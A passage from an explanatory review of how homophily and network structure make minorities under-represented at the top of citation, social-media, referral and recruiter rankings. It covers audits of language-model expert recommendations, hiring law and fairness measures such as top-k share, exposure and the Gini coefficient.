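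The matching is also fairly loose. Kong and colleagues checked some pairs by hand, but only pairs that passed a much stricter similarity test than the main comparison used. Some of these pairs shared an author, which would tend to hide any bias, since readers may credit both papers to the same team. Citation counts also can't show whether anyone intended to discriminate.

### Activity and output

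People who do more tend to collect more ties. In the physics data, women published less than men at every career stage, and 38% of women stopped publishing after their first year, compared with 28% of men. Men also cited their own earlier work relatively more often. Huang, Gates, Sinatra and Barabási, cited by Kong and colleagues, found similar rates of publication and citation for men and women after accounting for career length. If so, men's higher totals come largely from longer careers.

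On social media, differences in activity would favour women. The median woman on Twitter tweeted more and followed more people than the median man. Women on Instagram gave 39% more likes and wrote 69% more comments than men. Activity therefore can't explain men's lead at the top of those networks, unless the most popular men are unusually active.

The usual way to control for output is to compare people who have published the same amount, but this can remove part of the effect of homophily. A researcher whom few people cite may get fewer job offers, leave sooner and so publish less. Comparing only people with equally long careers would then hide some of the damage. A better design would record output and citations each year and check which falls first.

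Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, describes a test for rankings whose formula is secret. The test uses legitimate features, such as education, to predict both rank and group membership, then checks whether the prediction errors are associated. If they are, those features don't fully explain the gap between groups. But the association could come from homophily, direct bias or a relevant feature that nobody recorded.

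### Direct bias

Women can also lose top places because men and women both favour men, and evening out the group sizes would not solve that problem.

In the estimates from the six research fields, both men and women tended to cite men, which looks more like a shared preference for men than homophily in both groups. Kong and colleagues describe a study by Dworkin and colleagues, which found that reference lists in leading neuroscience journals included papers with men as both first and last authors too often. Men's citations accounted for most of the imbalance, which was getting worse.

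Neither finding establishes bias against women as such. Older and better-known papers are mostly by men, so someone who cites the best-known work without noticing names will mostly cite men. The six-field study tries to separate this effect of fame from preference by including preferential attachment in its model. But it sets the strength of preferential attachment to the value that best reproduces the observed gap, so the model fits closely partly because it was tuned to do so. For most of the networks, the chosen value also gave existing citations little weight, so the estimates of preference may include some of the effect of fame.

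An experiment could distinguish shared bias from homophily in a particular kind of choice, such as whom to cite. Researchers could show people the same abstract or profile under a man's or a woman's name, assigned at random, and ask whether they would cite or follow the author. Under a shared bias, both men and women would be less likely to say yes when the name was a woman's. Under homophily, men would be less likely to say yes and women more likely. If the name made no difference, the gap would have to come from fame, timing or who meets whom.

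### Gender inferred from names

These studies of Twitter, Instagram and citations all infer gender for at least some people, usually from first names. Nilizadeh and colleagues used US census records and, where possible, software that classifies profile pictures. The two methods disagreed in 654 of the 7,737 cases (about 8%) where both gave a definite answer. Of the accounts in the sample, 38% had neither a recognisable first name nor a usable picture. Kong and colleagues could not classify authors who give only initials, or most authors with Korean or Japanese names. They argue that this probably affects men and women similarly, but they could not check this directly.

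Random errors in labeling gender tend to make a shortfall look smaller. Suppose women are 20% of a field and 5% of its top 1%, and the method mislabels one in ten women and one in ten men. Women then appear to be 26% of the field and 14% of the top 1%, so they appear to have more than half of their proportional share of top positions when they actually have a quarter. Errors that depend on rank or nationality could make the shortfall look smaller or larger.

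Inferred gender is less of a problem for studying direct bias, because a reader who has never met an author must also infer gender from the name alone. Nilizadeh and colleagues therefore describe their subject as perceived gender.

### Missing ties

A group can also rank too low because the data leave out more of its ties than of other groups'. People forget contacts, and some are embarrassed to report them. Automated collection also has gaps. Twitter's search tool over-represented well-connected users, and Wikipedia's published records of clicks between pages leave out rarely used links.

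Stamm, Neuhäuser and colleagues (2020), in *Simulating systematic bias in attributed social networks*, deleted ties from simulated and real networks and then ranked people by degree. Deleting ties at random did not change the minority's place in the ranking, but deleting them selectively could raise or lower it considerably, depending on which ties were missing and how homophilous the network was.

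The earlier block model of 1,000 people, with a 20% minority, shows why. A minority member has about 10 ties within the group and 8 outside it, while a majority member has about 40 within and 2 outside. If the data omit half the ties between groups, the minority member drops from 18 ties to 14 and the majority member only from 42 to 41. If the data omit half the ties within groups, the minority member drops to 13 and the majority member to 22, so the minority looks much less disadvantaged than it is.

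It is impossible to tell from a single record of a network how many ties are missing unless one makes strong assumptions about the true network. Shen and colleagues therefore use two independent records of the same ties. Suppose there are 100 true ties of some kind, and each record misses 40% of them. Each record then contains 60 ties. On average, 36 ties appear in both records, 24 only in the first, and 24 only in the second. The share of ties in one record that are missing from the other is 24/60, which recovers the 40%. Dividing 60 by 0.6 gives the true total of 100.

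Shen and colleagues make this estimate separately for ties within the minority, within the majority and between the two. They use the corrected totals to calculate what share of each top-*k* list the minority should hold. They then fill the list to match, taking the highest-ranked remaining person from whichever group is due the next place. The method aims to recover the ranking that complete data would have produced, which may itself be unequal.

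They applied a version of this method to contact diaries from a high school in Marseille, where students listed whom they had met. Each contact between a girl and a boy could appear in both students' diaries, which served as the two records. Boys left out an estimated 53% of their contacts with girls, while girls left out an estimated 39% of theirs with boys. The ranking counted how many diaries named each student, so boys' omissions lowered girls' positions. Girls were 45% of the students analysed but only one of the top ten in the original ranking, compared with four after the correction.

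If the order were random, the top ten would include one girl or none only about 2% of the time, so the original shortfall was probably not just luck. The correction is less certain because the method assumes that nobody reports a contact that didn't happen. If girls reported brief encounters that boys did not regard as contacts, the method would wrongly count these as contacts the boys forgot. It also assumes that the two students in a contact forget independently. If both tend to forget the same short conversations, the true number of missing contacts is higher than the estimate.

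Shen and colleagues also left out two biology classes in which contact between girls and boys was more common, which reduced the group to 83 students. Including those classes might have changed the result. The correction adjusts how many girls appear in the top ten, but it still picks them by the number of diaries they appear in, so it can't identify which girls the boys forgot. The diaries come from a project that also tracked contacts with wearable sensors, which could provide an independent check on the corrected ranking.

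## Where network position enters search and hiring

Researchers themselves calculated most of the rankings discussed so far. Employers, journalists and students act on other lists of scholars and job candidates, and researchers often say that network position shapes these too. There is reasonable evidence for this in citation-based search and job referrals, but much less for the search tools that recruiters use.

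### Citation counts in scholar search

Google Scholar's topic pages list researchers by citation count, which amounts to ranking them by in-degree. In *Whose Name Comes Up?*, Barolo, Valentin and colleagues (2025) used the network science page to look up the most cited people in that field.

Barolo and colleagues write that scholar search relies mainly on citation counts and related measures, which favour established researchers. They did not test this claim. But a list sorted purely by citations necessarily reproduces any citation gap between groups, such as the one between men and women in physics.

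Sorting by citations may also widen the gap, since authors at the top of the list are likely to gain more readers and citations. Daniele Barolo described this feedback loop to Computer Weekly but did not quantify it.

### Asking a language model for experts

People also ask large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, to recommend experts. A model that answers without looking up data such as citation counts generates names from patterns in the text it learned from. If well-connected researchers appear more often in that text, the model could favour them without calculating any network score.

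Three related audits, the first by Barolo and colleagues, tested whom the models name. The second *Whose Name Comes Up?* (Espín-Noboa and Méndez, 2026) covered more models and tried to steer them. The third *Whose Name Comes Up?* (Sánchez-Guzmán, Eberhard and colleagues, 2026) went beyond physics and varied who was supposedly asking.

| Audit | Models | What the prompts asked for | Reference population |
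|---|---|---|---|
| Barolo and colleagues | 6 | Physicists, chosen by influence, subfield, period, career stage or similarity to a named person | 468,090 authors in American Physical Society (APS) journals |
| Espín-Noboa and Méndez | 22 | The same, sometimes with instructions about gender, ethnicity or fame | APS authors |
| Sánchez-Guzmán and colleagues | 43 | One, five or ten professors in one of six fields, for a user in one of five countries | 6.7 million scholars |

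All three repeated their prompts many times, checked the names against publication records, and inferred gender and ethnicity from names.

The models strongly favoured prominent people. In the first audit, the physicists they recommended ranked on average at the 70th percentile or higher for publications and citations, and above the 90th when the prompt asked for the top five experts. Nearly half of the people Google's Gemma 2 9B recommended were Nobel laureates, who make up about 3 in 10,000 academics.

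The models often returned established researchers when asked for junior ones, which is more telling than returning influential people when asked for influential people. In the third audit, their answers matched the requested career stage about 33 percentage points more often for senior professors than for junior ones.

Four of the six models in the first audit named only men when asked for the top five physicists. Most models named more women in physics education research, where 32% of authors are women, than in condensed matter physics, where 14% are.

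Across all tasks, men and women each made up a larger share of the recommendations than of APS authors. Both could be overrepresented because the software labels some names as neutral or unknown, and people with those names were underrepresented. Men's larger share therefore does not show that women lost places to them.

The same problem affects the "parity" score that Espín-Noboa and Méndez use. If $p_f$ is a group's share of the recommendations and $q_f$ its share of the reference population, the score is

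$$\text{parity} = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_f |p_f - q_f|$$

A score of 1 means that every group has its proportional share. The 22 models scored between 0.54 and 0.70 for gender. A shortage of women can't explain scores this low, because in a field with 14% women and no unclassified names, a list with no women would still score 0.86. The most likely cause is the unclassified names.

The scores for citations are lower, at 0.31 to 0.44, and easier to interpret. Espín-Noboa and Méndez divided authors into the less-cited half, the next 30%, the next 15% and the top 5%. A list with nobody from the less-cited half can score at most 0.50, so these scores suggest that the lists heavily favour highly cited authors.

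**Ethnicity and country.** All six models in the first audit under-represented authors with Asian names and over-represented authors with White names. People with Asian names were the largest group among APS authors, so their under-representation can't be explained by being outnumbered. Later entry into the field might be part of the explanation, since the records go back to 1893 and recent entrants have had less time to become famous. Researchers based in the United States made up 30% of APS authors but more than half of the recommendations in every task.

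Small fields had a different disadvantage, because the models more often named people who do not appear in the records. Condensed matter physics has about 86,000 APS authors and physics education research about 1,000. Of the people Mixtral 8x7B named as experts in condensed matter, 95% appear in the records, compared with 32% for physics education research. For Llama 3.1 70B, the figures were 89% and 72%. Some of the people missing from the records may be real researchers who publish elsewhere, but invented names probably take some places that could have gone to real members of a small field.

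Espín-Noboa and Méndez found that making the models' output more random changed the names but hardly changed the mix of people. Asking for a gender-balanced list made the list more balanced, but fewer of the names belonged to real physicists. Asking only for women reduced accuracy further, while asking only for men did not. When Google's Gemini models could search the web, their accuracy stayed about the same or improved slightly, but their lists of 100 experts became less diverse. Link-based scores could directly affect the lists through web search, though the audit did not test whether they did.

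In the third audit, the country in the prompt mattered much more than the prompt's language or the user's role. Placing the user in Japan gave the lists that varied least by ethnicity and country and had the most highly cited people. Longer lists scored better on parity, mostly because short lists tend to match the field's makeup less closely by chance. In a field with 30% women, a list of one person picked at random would score 0.58 on average, and a list of ten would score 0.89.

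These audits compare the recommended scholars with everyone in a field, not with a list sorted by citations, so they don't show whether asking a model is better or worse for a minority than using ordinary scholar search. They cover models from 2025 and earlier, such as GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and newer models may behave differently.

### Job referrals

When an employer asks its staff to recommend people, an applicant's chances depend on who they know at the company. This is similar to ranking applicants by degree but counting only their ties to current employees. *Inequality's Economic and Social Roots* (2025) reports ample evidence that people hired through referrals are more productive and stay longer, which gives employers a reason to hire this way.

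*Seeing Through Color Blindness* (Okafor, 2020) gives a simple example of how this can disadvantage a minority. A company has three employees, A and B from the majority and C from the minority. The majority also makes up two thirds of the applicants. All three employees prefer their own group equally strongly. A and B each know four majority applicants and one minority applicant, while C knows two of each.

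For example, a company with two majority employees and one minority employee might have applicants in the same proportion, four from the majority and two from the minority. If each employee knows every applicant in their own group and half of those in the other, the majority applicants have ten ties to employees, or 2.5 each, and the minority applicants have four, or 2 each. This gap arises even if nobody looks at an applicant's group.

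The gap widens if the company is selective. Suppose it interviews only applicants whom all three employees know. A and B know all four majority applicants and C knows two of them, so half of the majority applicants get an interview. C knows both minority applicants, but A and B know only one each. If A and B's ties are random, they know the same minority applicant half of the time, so each minority applicant has a 25% chance of an interview. Majority applicants are therefore twice as likely to get an interview, although they have only 25% more ties on average.

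Group size is not the only possible cause. In *The Role of Referrals in Immobility, Inequality, and Inefficiency in Labor Markets*, Bolte, Immorlica and Jackson (2020) model two groups, blue and green, whose employment rates can differ. They call a group homophilous if the share of its referrals that go to its own members is larger than the group's share of the population.

Suppose each group has 100 workers, with 80 blue workers and 60 green workers in jobs. Each employed person refers one person, and 80% of referrals stay within the group. The numbers of referrals are then

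$$\text{blue: } 0.8\times 80 + 0.2\times 60 = 76 \qquad\qquad \text{green: } 0.2\times 80 + 0.8\times 60 = 64$$

Without homophily, each group would get 70 referrals. If referrals are spread at random within each group, about 53% of blue workers and 47% of green workers get at least one. About 18% of blue workers and 14% of green workers get two or more, so the relative gap is again larger among the people with the most ties.

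If referrals lead to jobs, blue workers' lead in employment helps to sustain itself. *Inequality's Economic and Social Roots* cites causal evidence from various settings that referrals make friends' employment and wages more alike. Referrals favour whichever group is better employed, so a small elite could gain while a majority loses out. The examples show how a gap can arise, but its size in practice depends on how much weight employers give to referrals and who gets to make them.

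### LinkedIn's suggestions and job moves

The connections a platform suggests can also affect who hears about jobs. *A causal test of the strength of weak ties* (Rajkumar, Saint-Jacques and colleagues, 2022) analysed several large randomised experiments on LinkedIn's People You May Know feature. The experiments came out of engineers' adjustments to the algorithm, according to Scientific American's *A Massive LinkedIn Study Reveals Who Actually Helps You Get That Job*.

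The experiments covered more than 20 million people over five years, during which users formed 2 billion new ties and started 600,000 new jobs. The experiments randomly varied how many of a user's ties were weak, that is, to acquaintances rather than close contacts. Weaker ties led to more job moves, but only up to a point. Weak ties helped most in more digital industries.

This is strong evidence that an algorithm's choice of whom to suggest can affect careers. The study's summary reports differences by industry and type of tie, but none by gender or ethnicity. The experiments varied the strength of people's ties, not where people placed in a ranking. Simulations suggest that a minority can receive less than its proportionate share of suggestions, so it might miss out on jobs too, but the LinkedIn results do not show this.

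### Recruiter search

A recruiter's search results could depend on two network signals, a candidate's popularity (such as their number of connections) and their distance from the recruiter, counted in ties. LinkedIn offers distance at least as an optional filter for recruiters. It is much harder to establish how much weight the ranking formula gives to either signal.

A distance filter could have a large effect even if the search ignores popularity. In the earlier block model of 1,000 people with a 20% minority, only about 2 of a majority recruiter's 42 direct contacts belong to the minority, so a search limited to direct contacts returns a list that is about 5% minority. Including contacts of contacts raises this to about 10%, still half of the minority's share of the population.

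More than half of a minority recruiter's direct contacts belong to the minority, so the same filter would favour the minority when that recruiter uses it. The overall effect therefore depends on who the recruiters are and on what the platform does to the list afterwards. LinkedIn, for example, has re-ranked candidates in its recruiter search to balance gender.

### Which rules reach a ranking

The European Union's AI Act classifies AI systems intended for recruitment as high-risk, including systems that filter applications or evaluate candidates. This covers a tool that ranks candidates, even if a person makes the final choice. It probably doesn't cover a general scholar search or a feature that suggests friends, because their providers don't intend them for hiring.

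The obligations for these systems will apply from 2 December 2027. An amendment postponed them from 2 August 2026, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), and the European Parliament's *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026) confirms the new date. The Act will require providers to examine their data for possible bias, but it sets no minimum share of the top places for any group. The amendment also extends the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). This matters because calculating a minority's share of a ranking requires knowing or estimating who belongs to that minority.

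New York City began enforcing Local Law 144 in July 2023. The law requires employers to commission a yearly bias audit of automated tools that substantially assist hiring or promotion decisions, and to publish a summary. The rules explicitly cover tools that produce rankings. The audit reports an "impact ratio" for each gender and ethnic group. For a tool that selects people, this is the group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. For a tool that scores people, the ratio compares groups by the share of their members who score above the median.

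The impact ratio at the median understates the effect of homophily at the top of the ranking. In the growth model, with a 20% minority and mild homophily of *h* = 0.6, the minority's impact ratio is 0.86 at the median, about 0.60 among the top 10%, and about 0.36 among the top 1%. An employer who contacts only the first few people on a list could therefore publish a reassuring figure even though the top of the list is very unequal. The law sets no minimum ratio, and it applies to people who have applied for a job, so it does not cover a recruiter's search for people who haven't.

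US federal agencies adopted the four-fifths rule in their 1978 guidelines on employee selection. Under the rule, they would generally regard a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. If a company interviews 10% of its male applicants and 7% of its female applicants, the ratio is 70%, which is below the threshold.

The rule applies to a selection, so it can't be applied to a ranked list until somebody decides how far down the list to select. In the growth model example, the same list passes if the employer takes the top half and fails if it takes the top tenth. The guidelines also say that evidence that justifies using a test as a pass-or-fail screen may not be enough to justify ranking people by their scores, if ranking has a greater adverse impact.

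The legal basis for such claims is disparate impact, under which a practice can be unlawful because of its unequal results even if nobody intended to discriminate. An executive order of April 2025 directed federal agencies to make enforcing it a low priority. Workers could still sue employers themselves, because the order did not repeal the employment statute, in which Congress had expressly included disparate impact in 1991. But they would need to identify the practice that caused the gap, which is difficult when the ranking formula is secret.

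## When an unequal ranking is unfair, and how to measure it

Judging whether a ranking is unfair requires a standard of fairness. Most researchers compare the minority's share of the top places with its share of the population. Whether proportional representation is a reasonable standard depends on what the ranking is for, and on an assumption about the groups that data on network ties can't test.

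### True importance and the observed score

Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, distinguish the qualities a decision should rest on from the data that stand in for them. A college might want to admit students with grit, for example, but it can see only their answers to a questionnaire about grit. Shen and colleagues apply this distinction to networks. Each person has an "oracle score", their true importance, which nobody can observe, and an observed score, such as their number of ties. The ranking is systematically biased if people with the same true importance tend to get different observed scores depending on their group.

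Because the true scores are hidden, anyone judging the ranking has to assume something about them. One assumption, which Friedler and colleagues call "what you see is what you get", is that the difference between any two people's observed scores is close to the true difference. Another, "we're all equal", is that the groups have nearly the same distribution of true scores, although individuals within each group may differ greatly. "We're all equal" can also mean that the groups may differ in ability, but for reasons outside their members' control, such as the quality of their schools, so the decision should treat the groups as if they were equal.

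Friedler and colleagues show that the two assumptions call for different procedures. If the observed scores are accurate, it is fair to treat people with similar scores similarly, and forcing the groups' results to match is unfair to people who are better qualified. If the data understate one group, ranking by score carries that distortion into the results, and forcing the groups' results to match removes it, provided that the groups really are equal. In a network ranking, a minority's shortfall should therefore stand under the first assumption, but under the second any systematic departure from proportional representation is an error.

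The two assumptions can both be true. If both held exactly, each group would get about its proportional share of the top places without any correction, so a clear shortfall in a large network suggests that at least one of them is false. Even a small departure from them can produce a large shortfall. In the earlier block model where the minority averaged 46 ties and the majority 49, the minority held less than half of its proportional share of the top 10%.

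### Why data on ties can't settle the question

This example again uses the block model of 1,000 people with a 20% minority. In the recorded network, 5% of same-group pairs and 1% of mixed pairs have a tie. The table shows three true networks that could have produced this record if some ties between the groups are missing at random.

| True share of mixed pairs with a tie | Ties between groups missing from the record | True average ties, minority | True average ties, majority | Minority's true share of the top 10% |
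|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 18 | 42 | Practically none |
| 5% | 80% | 50 | 50 | About 20% |
| 10% | 90% | 90 | 60 | Practically all |

The records look the same in all three cases, including their random variation, so no analysis of a single record could tell the cases apart. Shen and colleagues describe the two assumptions as ways of filling this gap. The first row follows from "what you see is what you get", the second from "we're all equal", and the third from neither.

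They tested the effect of a wrong guess in simulations, comparing several corrected rankings with the ranking by true ties. Imposing proportional representation worked well when the true ranking was proportional. When the record was complete and the true ranking was not proportional, it gave worse results than leaving the ranking alone. In a case like the third row, where the minority should have had more than its proportional share, it removed only part of the bias.

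A second, independent record of the same ties could distinguish these cases, as with the contact diaries from the Marseille high school. It would show who really had ties with whom, but not whether the people with the most ties are the most important. In some uses, they are. If a health agency wants to vaccinate the people most likely to spread an infection, it needs to know how many contacts each person has, and a proportional list would protect fewer people. A hiring committee, however, uses citations as a stand-in for research quality, which even a complete citation record doesn't measure directly.

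### The case for proportional representation, and the merit objection

The strongest reason to use proportional representation for network rankings comes from the growth model. Everyone in the model has the same ability, so "we're all equal" is true by construction. Yet with *h* = 0.8, a 20% minority gets only about 5% of the places in the top 1%. If we have no reason to think two groups differ in the quality that matters, and good reason to think homophily lowers one group's scores, a proportional list is a better guess at the true ranking than the list by degree.

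Some lists also serve as samples of a group. *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings* (Singh and Joachims, 2018) gives the example of an image search for "CEO", where a user may expect the results to show roughly the real proportion of men and women among chief executives. The results could be misleading even if every picture were relevant.

The main objection is that groups can differ in merit within a particular pool of candidates, whatever is true of the wider population. Singh and Joachims illustrate this with a website that ranks three men and three women for employers. Each candidate's relevance is the probability that an employer searching for that job would find them suitable. When the men's relevance is 0.81, 0.80 and 0.79 and the women's is 0.78, 0.77 and 0.76, giving the two groups equal exposure makes the ranking only 0.4% less useful to employers. If the women's relevance is instead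 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01, equal exposure produces the same ranking, but about every second candidate is unsuitable. The candidates who lose places can also object, since they are better qualified than those who replace them.

A list can also be proportional without giving minority candidates a real chance. Friedler and colleagues discuss an example from Cynthia Dwork and co-authors in which an employer deliberately interviews underqualified minority candidates. The interview list looks balanced, but only white applicants get jobs.

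The merit objection is much weaker when people are ranked by their number of ties (degree), because degree depends partly on the size of a person's group. Oliveira and colleagues found that a group making up less than 25% of the network can even fall in the ranking by becoming more close-knit. Anyone who defends a degree ranking on merit therefore has to explain why belonging to a larger group should count as merit.

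This reply shows only that degree is a biased measure of merit, not that the groups are equal. A correction that removed just the effect of homophily might leave some other gap in place. The argument also applies when the ranking favours the minority. In a heterophilous network, a 20% minority can hold 80% of the top tenth, and proportional representation would require it to give up three quarters of those places. Espín-Noboa and colleagues accept this symmetry and count a ranking as unfair whichever group it favours, though someone who cares mainly about historical disadvantage might reject it.

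### Does the cause of the gap matter?

*On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity* (Hertweck, Heitz and Loi, 2020) examines the common view that proportional representation is right when a gap comes from injustice. Statistical parity means that a decision selects the same fraction of each group. For a ranked list, this is the same as proportional representation at a given cut-off.

They point out that "we're all equal" could mean that groups have the same potential at birth or that they have the same abilities now. "Life's bias" turns equal potential into unequal ability, for instance through better schools or well-connected parents. "Measurement bias" makes equal ability look unequal in the data. Homophily in a citation network could cause both. If two researchers do equally good work but one is cited less because she belongs to a small group, that is measurement bias. If she then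 fails to get a grant because of the missing citations, and so learns and publishes less, the difference in her later work is life's bias, and better data would not remove it.

Hertweck and colleagues use two counterexamples to reject the natural rule that parity should be required if and only if the gap in the data comes from measurement errors or unjust social differences. They conclude that knowing whether a gap is unjust does not settle whether to require parity. If unequal schooling has left one group with fewer skilled surgeons, the injustice is real, but a hospital that hires surgeons in proportion to population could harm patients, who did nothing to cause it. Proportional selection is easier to justify for a fellowship that pays for training, because the fellowship can help repair the damage done by unequal schooling.

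Friedler and colleagues cite a related idea from the economist John Roemer, who argues that people should be held responsible for their effort and choices but not for the circumstances of their birth. In his view, much of the disagreement is about when in life to equalise opportunities. Network ties reflect both choice and circumstance, since people choose their friends, but largely from the schools, neighbourhoods and workplaces they happen to be in.

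### Proportional to which population?

A minority's proportional share depends on who is counted. Espín-Noboa and colleagues, like most researchers in this field, count everyone in the network. They note that this group is not the population of a country or the world, and that a different baseline, such as a quota, may suit some applications better.

The choice of baseline can change whether a ranking counts as fair. Women are 14% of authors in condensed matter physics and 32% in physics education research, according to the audit of language models by Barolo and colleagues. A list of leading physicists that is 20% women would over-represent women compared with condensed matter physics and under-represent them compared with physics education research. Using the network as the baseline also leaves out anyone who never entered it. If a field drives most women away before they publish, a list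 with the same share of women as the remaining authors will count as fair.

For a hiring tool, the natural baseline is the set of qualified applicants, but deciding who is qualified brings back the problem of measuring merit. If employers define qualified applicants as those with at least 500 citations, they build the citation gap into the baseline meant to detect it.

### Small groups, overlapping identities and individuals

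Chance alone often leaves a minority underrepresented in a short list. If three of ten people belong to a minority and the order is random, there is a 29% chance that none of them will be in the top three. Treating each place as a separate draw with a 70% chance of going to the majority would give 34%, which is wrong because nobody can occupy two places. *hyperFA\*IR* (2025) bases a fairness test for lists drawn from a limited pool of candidates on the hypergeometric distribution, which gives the correct figure.

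Dividing people by several characteristics at once quickly makes the groups small. Rampisela, Maistro and colleagues (2025), in *Stairway to Fairness*, grouped 523 users of a job recommender by degree, years of experience and field of study. Only 36 of the 54 possible combinations had any members. The median group had seven people and the smallest had one.

Yet checking each characteristic separately can miss the complete exclusion of people with a particular combination of characteristics. Suppose that half of 100 people are women, that 20 belong to an ethnic minority, and that 10 are women from that minority. A top ten with five majority women, three majority men and two minority men has the right share of women and of the ethnic minority, but no minority women. About a third of random top tens would also have none, so one such list is weak evidence of unfairness, though the same gap in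 many lists would be strong evidence. Most research on network rankings, including that of Espín-Noboa and colleagues, can't detect this gap because it divides people into only two groups.

Fairness between groups is also weak evidence of fairness to individuals. Rampisela and colleagues measured how good the recommendations from several language models were for each user. For one model's film recommendations, the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 for perfect equality to nearly 1 when one person has everything, was 0.13 between 12 groups but 0.71 between individuals. Part of this gap arises because averaging over a group hides differences among its members. But an evaluator who saw only the first figure would not know how badly some users were served. The study covers people who receive recommendations, but averaging hides differences among ranked people in the same way.

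### Measures based on places in the list

The simplest measure is the minority's top-*k* share, the percentage of the first *k* places that minority members hold. If a list ranks ten people and the three minority members are in places 4, 8 and 10, the share is 0% for the top three, 20% for the top five and 30% for the whole list, so a single value is of little use unless *k* is the number of people that readers look at.

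Shen and colleagues therefore use the full profile, which is the top-*k* share at every *k* from 1 to the length of the list. In this example, the share is 0% through third place, rises to 25% at fourth, falls to 14% by seventh and ends at 30%. No single list can have a 30% minority share at every *k*, because the share at *k* = 1 is either 0% or 100%. Shen and colleagues define proportional representation using the average profile over many networks from the same model, which can match the minority's population share at every *k*.

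Espín-Noboa and colleagues reduce the profile to one number, its average difference from the minority's population share, which they call the mean error. With a cut-off at every place,

$$\text{mean error} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\left(R_k - f\right)$$

where $R_k$ is the minority's top-*k* share, *f* is its population share and *n* is the length of the list. For the ten-person list the mean error is −0.147. That is well outside their fair range of −0.05 to 0.05, which they describe as arbitrary, so this list counts as unfair to the minority.

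If the minority members are in places 4, 5 and 6 instead, the mean error is −0.041 and the list counts as fair, even though the top three includes no one from the minority. The minority's share rises to 50% by the sixth place, and this surplus in the middle cancels most of the shortfall at the top. Espín-Noboa and colleagues acknowledge that such cancellation can occur and suggest that the ranking could still be called fair because it favours each group at some cut-offs. That is hard to accept if readers stop after three names. Averaging the absolute errors would prevent the cancellation, but the result, about 0.15 for both lists, would no longer show which group was behind.

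Another option is to compare pairs. Pairing each of the three minority members with each of the seven majority members gives 21 pairs. In the original list, the minority member ranks higher in five of them, or 24%, whereas a random order would give 50% on average. In the second list, the minority member ranks higher in 57% of the pairs, so the minority appears to be ahead.

### Exposure

Top-*k* shares treat all places above the cut-off alike and everything below it as worthless. Exposure measures give each place a weight that falls gradually with rank. Singh and Joachims use a logarithmic discount that is common in evaluating search engines:

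$$\text{exposure at rank } r = \frac{1}{\log_2(1+r)}$$

The first place has an exposure of 1, the second 0.63, the third 0.5 and the tenth 0.29. The minority members, in places 4, 8 and 10, have exposures of 0.43, 0.32 and 0.29. These add up to 1.04, or about 23% of the list's total of 4.54. Their mean exposure is 0.345, compared with 0.501 for the majority, a ratio of about 0.69. Under what Singh and Joachims call demographic parity, the two means would be equal. The ratio resembles the impact ratio in hiring audits, except that it weights people by their place instead of counting who passes a threshold.

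| Measure | Minority in places 4, 8 and 10 | Minority in places 4, 5 and 6 | Proportional value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-3 share | 0% | 0% | 30% |
| Top-5 share | 20% | 40% | 30% |
| Whole-list share | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Mean error | −0.147 | −0.041 | 0 |
| Pairs in which the minority member ranks higher | 24% | 57% | 50% |
| Exposure share | 23% | 26% | 30% |
| Mean exposure relative to the majority's | 0.69 | 0.81 | 1 |

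These exposure figures depend on the discount. If attention were proportional to 1/*r*, the minority in the original list would have 16% of it instead of 23%. The logarithmic discount is a convention, and Singh and Joachims suggest replacing it with the actual drop in attention where a website can measure that by experiment. Chance also affects these figures, as it does the top-*k* share. A random order of these ten people would give the minority this little exposure, or less, 15% of the time.

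### Measures based on scores

PageRank and other centrality scores rank people and also show how large the gaps between them are. One common approach uses this information by adding up each group's scores. φ-fairness requires the protected group to receive a chosen fraction φ of the total. If φ is set to the group's share of the population, this is a form of proportional representation.

A group can meet this standard and still be absent from the top. Suppose the ten people have scores of 20, 15, 12, 10.5, 10, 9.5, 8, 6, 5 and 4, and the minority members are in places 4, 5 and 6. Their scores add up to 30 out of 100, which is their proportional share, but the top three are all from the majority. The majority also has the four lowest scores, which bring its average down to 10, the same as the minority's. Something similar may have happened in the co-authorship network where women had a nearly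 proportional share of PageRank but the highest-ranked woman came 22nd.

A group's total score also doesn't show how it is divided among the group's members. Kariotakis and Konar (2026), in *FairRARI*, adjusted PageRank on a network of political books to raise one group's share of the total score from 47% to 90%. One method met this extreme target exactly, but gave 37 of the other group's 49 books (about 75%) a score of zero. Kariotakis and Konar propose adding a minimum score for each member of a group.

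The Gini coefficient measures inequality between individuals, regardless of group. With the scores sorted from lowest to highest, it is

$$G = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n}(2i-n-1)\,x_i}{n\sum_{i=1}^{n}x_i}$$

The Gini coefficient of the ten scores above is about 0.25. Espín-Noboa and colleagues call inequality low when the coefficient is below 0.3 and high when it is 0.6 or more. Swapping the group labels of any two people leaves the coefficient unchanged, so it can't show whether a minority is at a disadvantage. In the simulations by Espín-Noboa and colleagues, networks with preferential attachment but no homophily had a Gini coefficient of about 0.5 and no gap between the groups.

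The Gini coefficient of exposure is even less informative for a single list, because it depends only on the number of places. With the logarithmic discount, it is 0.22 for every order of ten people. It is useful for exposure added up over many lists, as in the studies of recommenders.

### Exposure relative to merit

For those who accept the merit objection, the goal is for exposure to match merit. Even a ranking in perfect order of merit can fail this test, because exposure falls much faster than merit does. In Singh and Joachims's example, the women's relevance is only 0.03 below the men's on average, but the men take the first three places. With the logarithmic discount, the men's mean exposure is 0.71 and the women's is 0.39, or 45% less. (Singh and Joachims put the difference at 30%, which is close to the gap of 29 percentage points between the groups' shares of exposure, 64.5% and 35.5%.)

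Their disparate treatment ratio divides each group's mean exposure by its mean relevance and then compares the two results:

$$\frac{\text{mean exposure of group 1}\,/\,\text{mean relevance of group 1}}{\text{mean exposure of group 2}\,/\,\text{mean relevance of group 2}}$$

A ratio of 1 means exposure is proportional to relevance. In the example, the ratio is about 1.75 in the men's favour. The original ten-person list would be fair by this standard only if the minority's mean relevance were 69% of the majority's. Singh and Joachims also define a version that replaces exposure with expected clicks, which depend on both exposure and relevance.

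Equal treatment of groups on average still allows unequal treatment of people within them. Biega, Gummadi and Weikum (2018), in *Equity of Attention*, ask for attention to be proportional to relevance for every individual. A single ranking can almost never achieve this, since two equally relevant people can't share a place. They therefore add up attention and relevance over a series of rankings and measure

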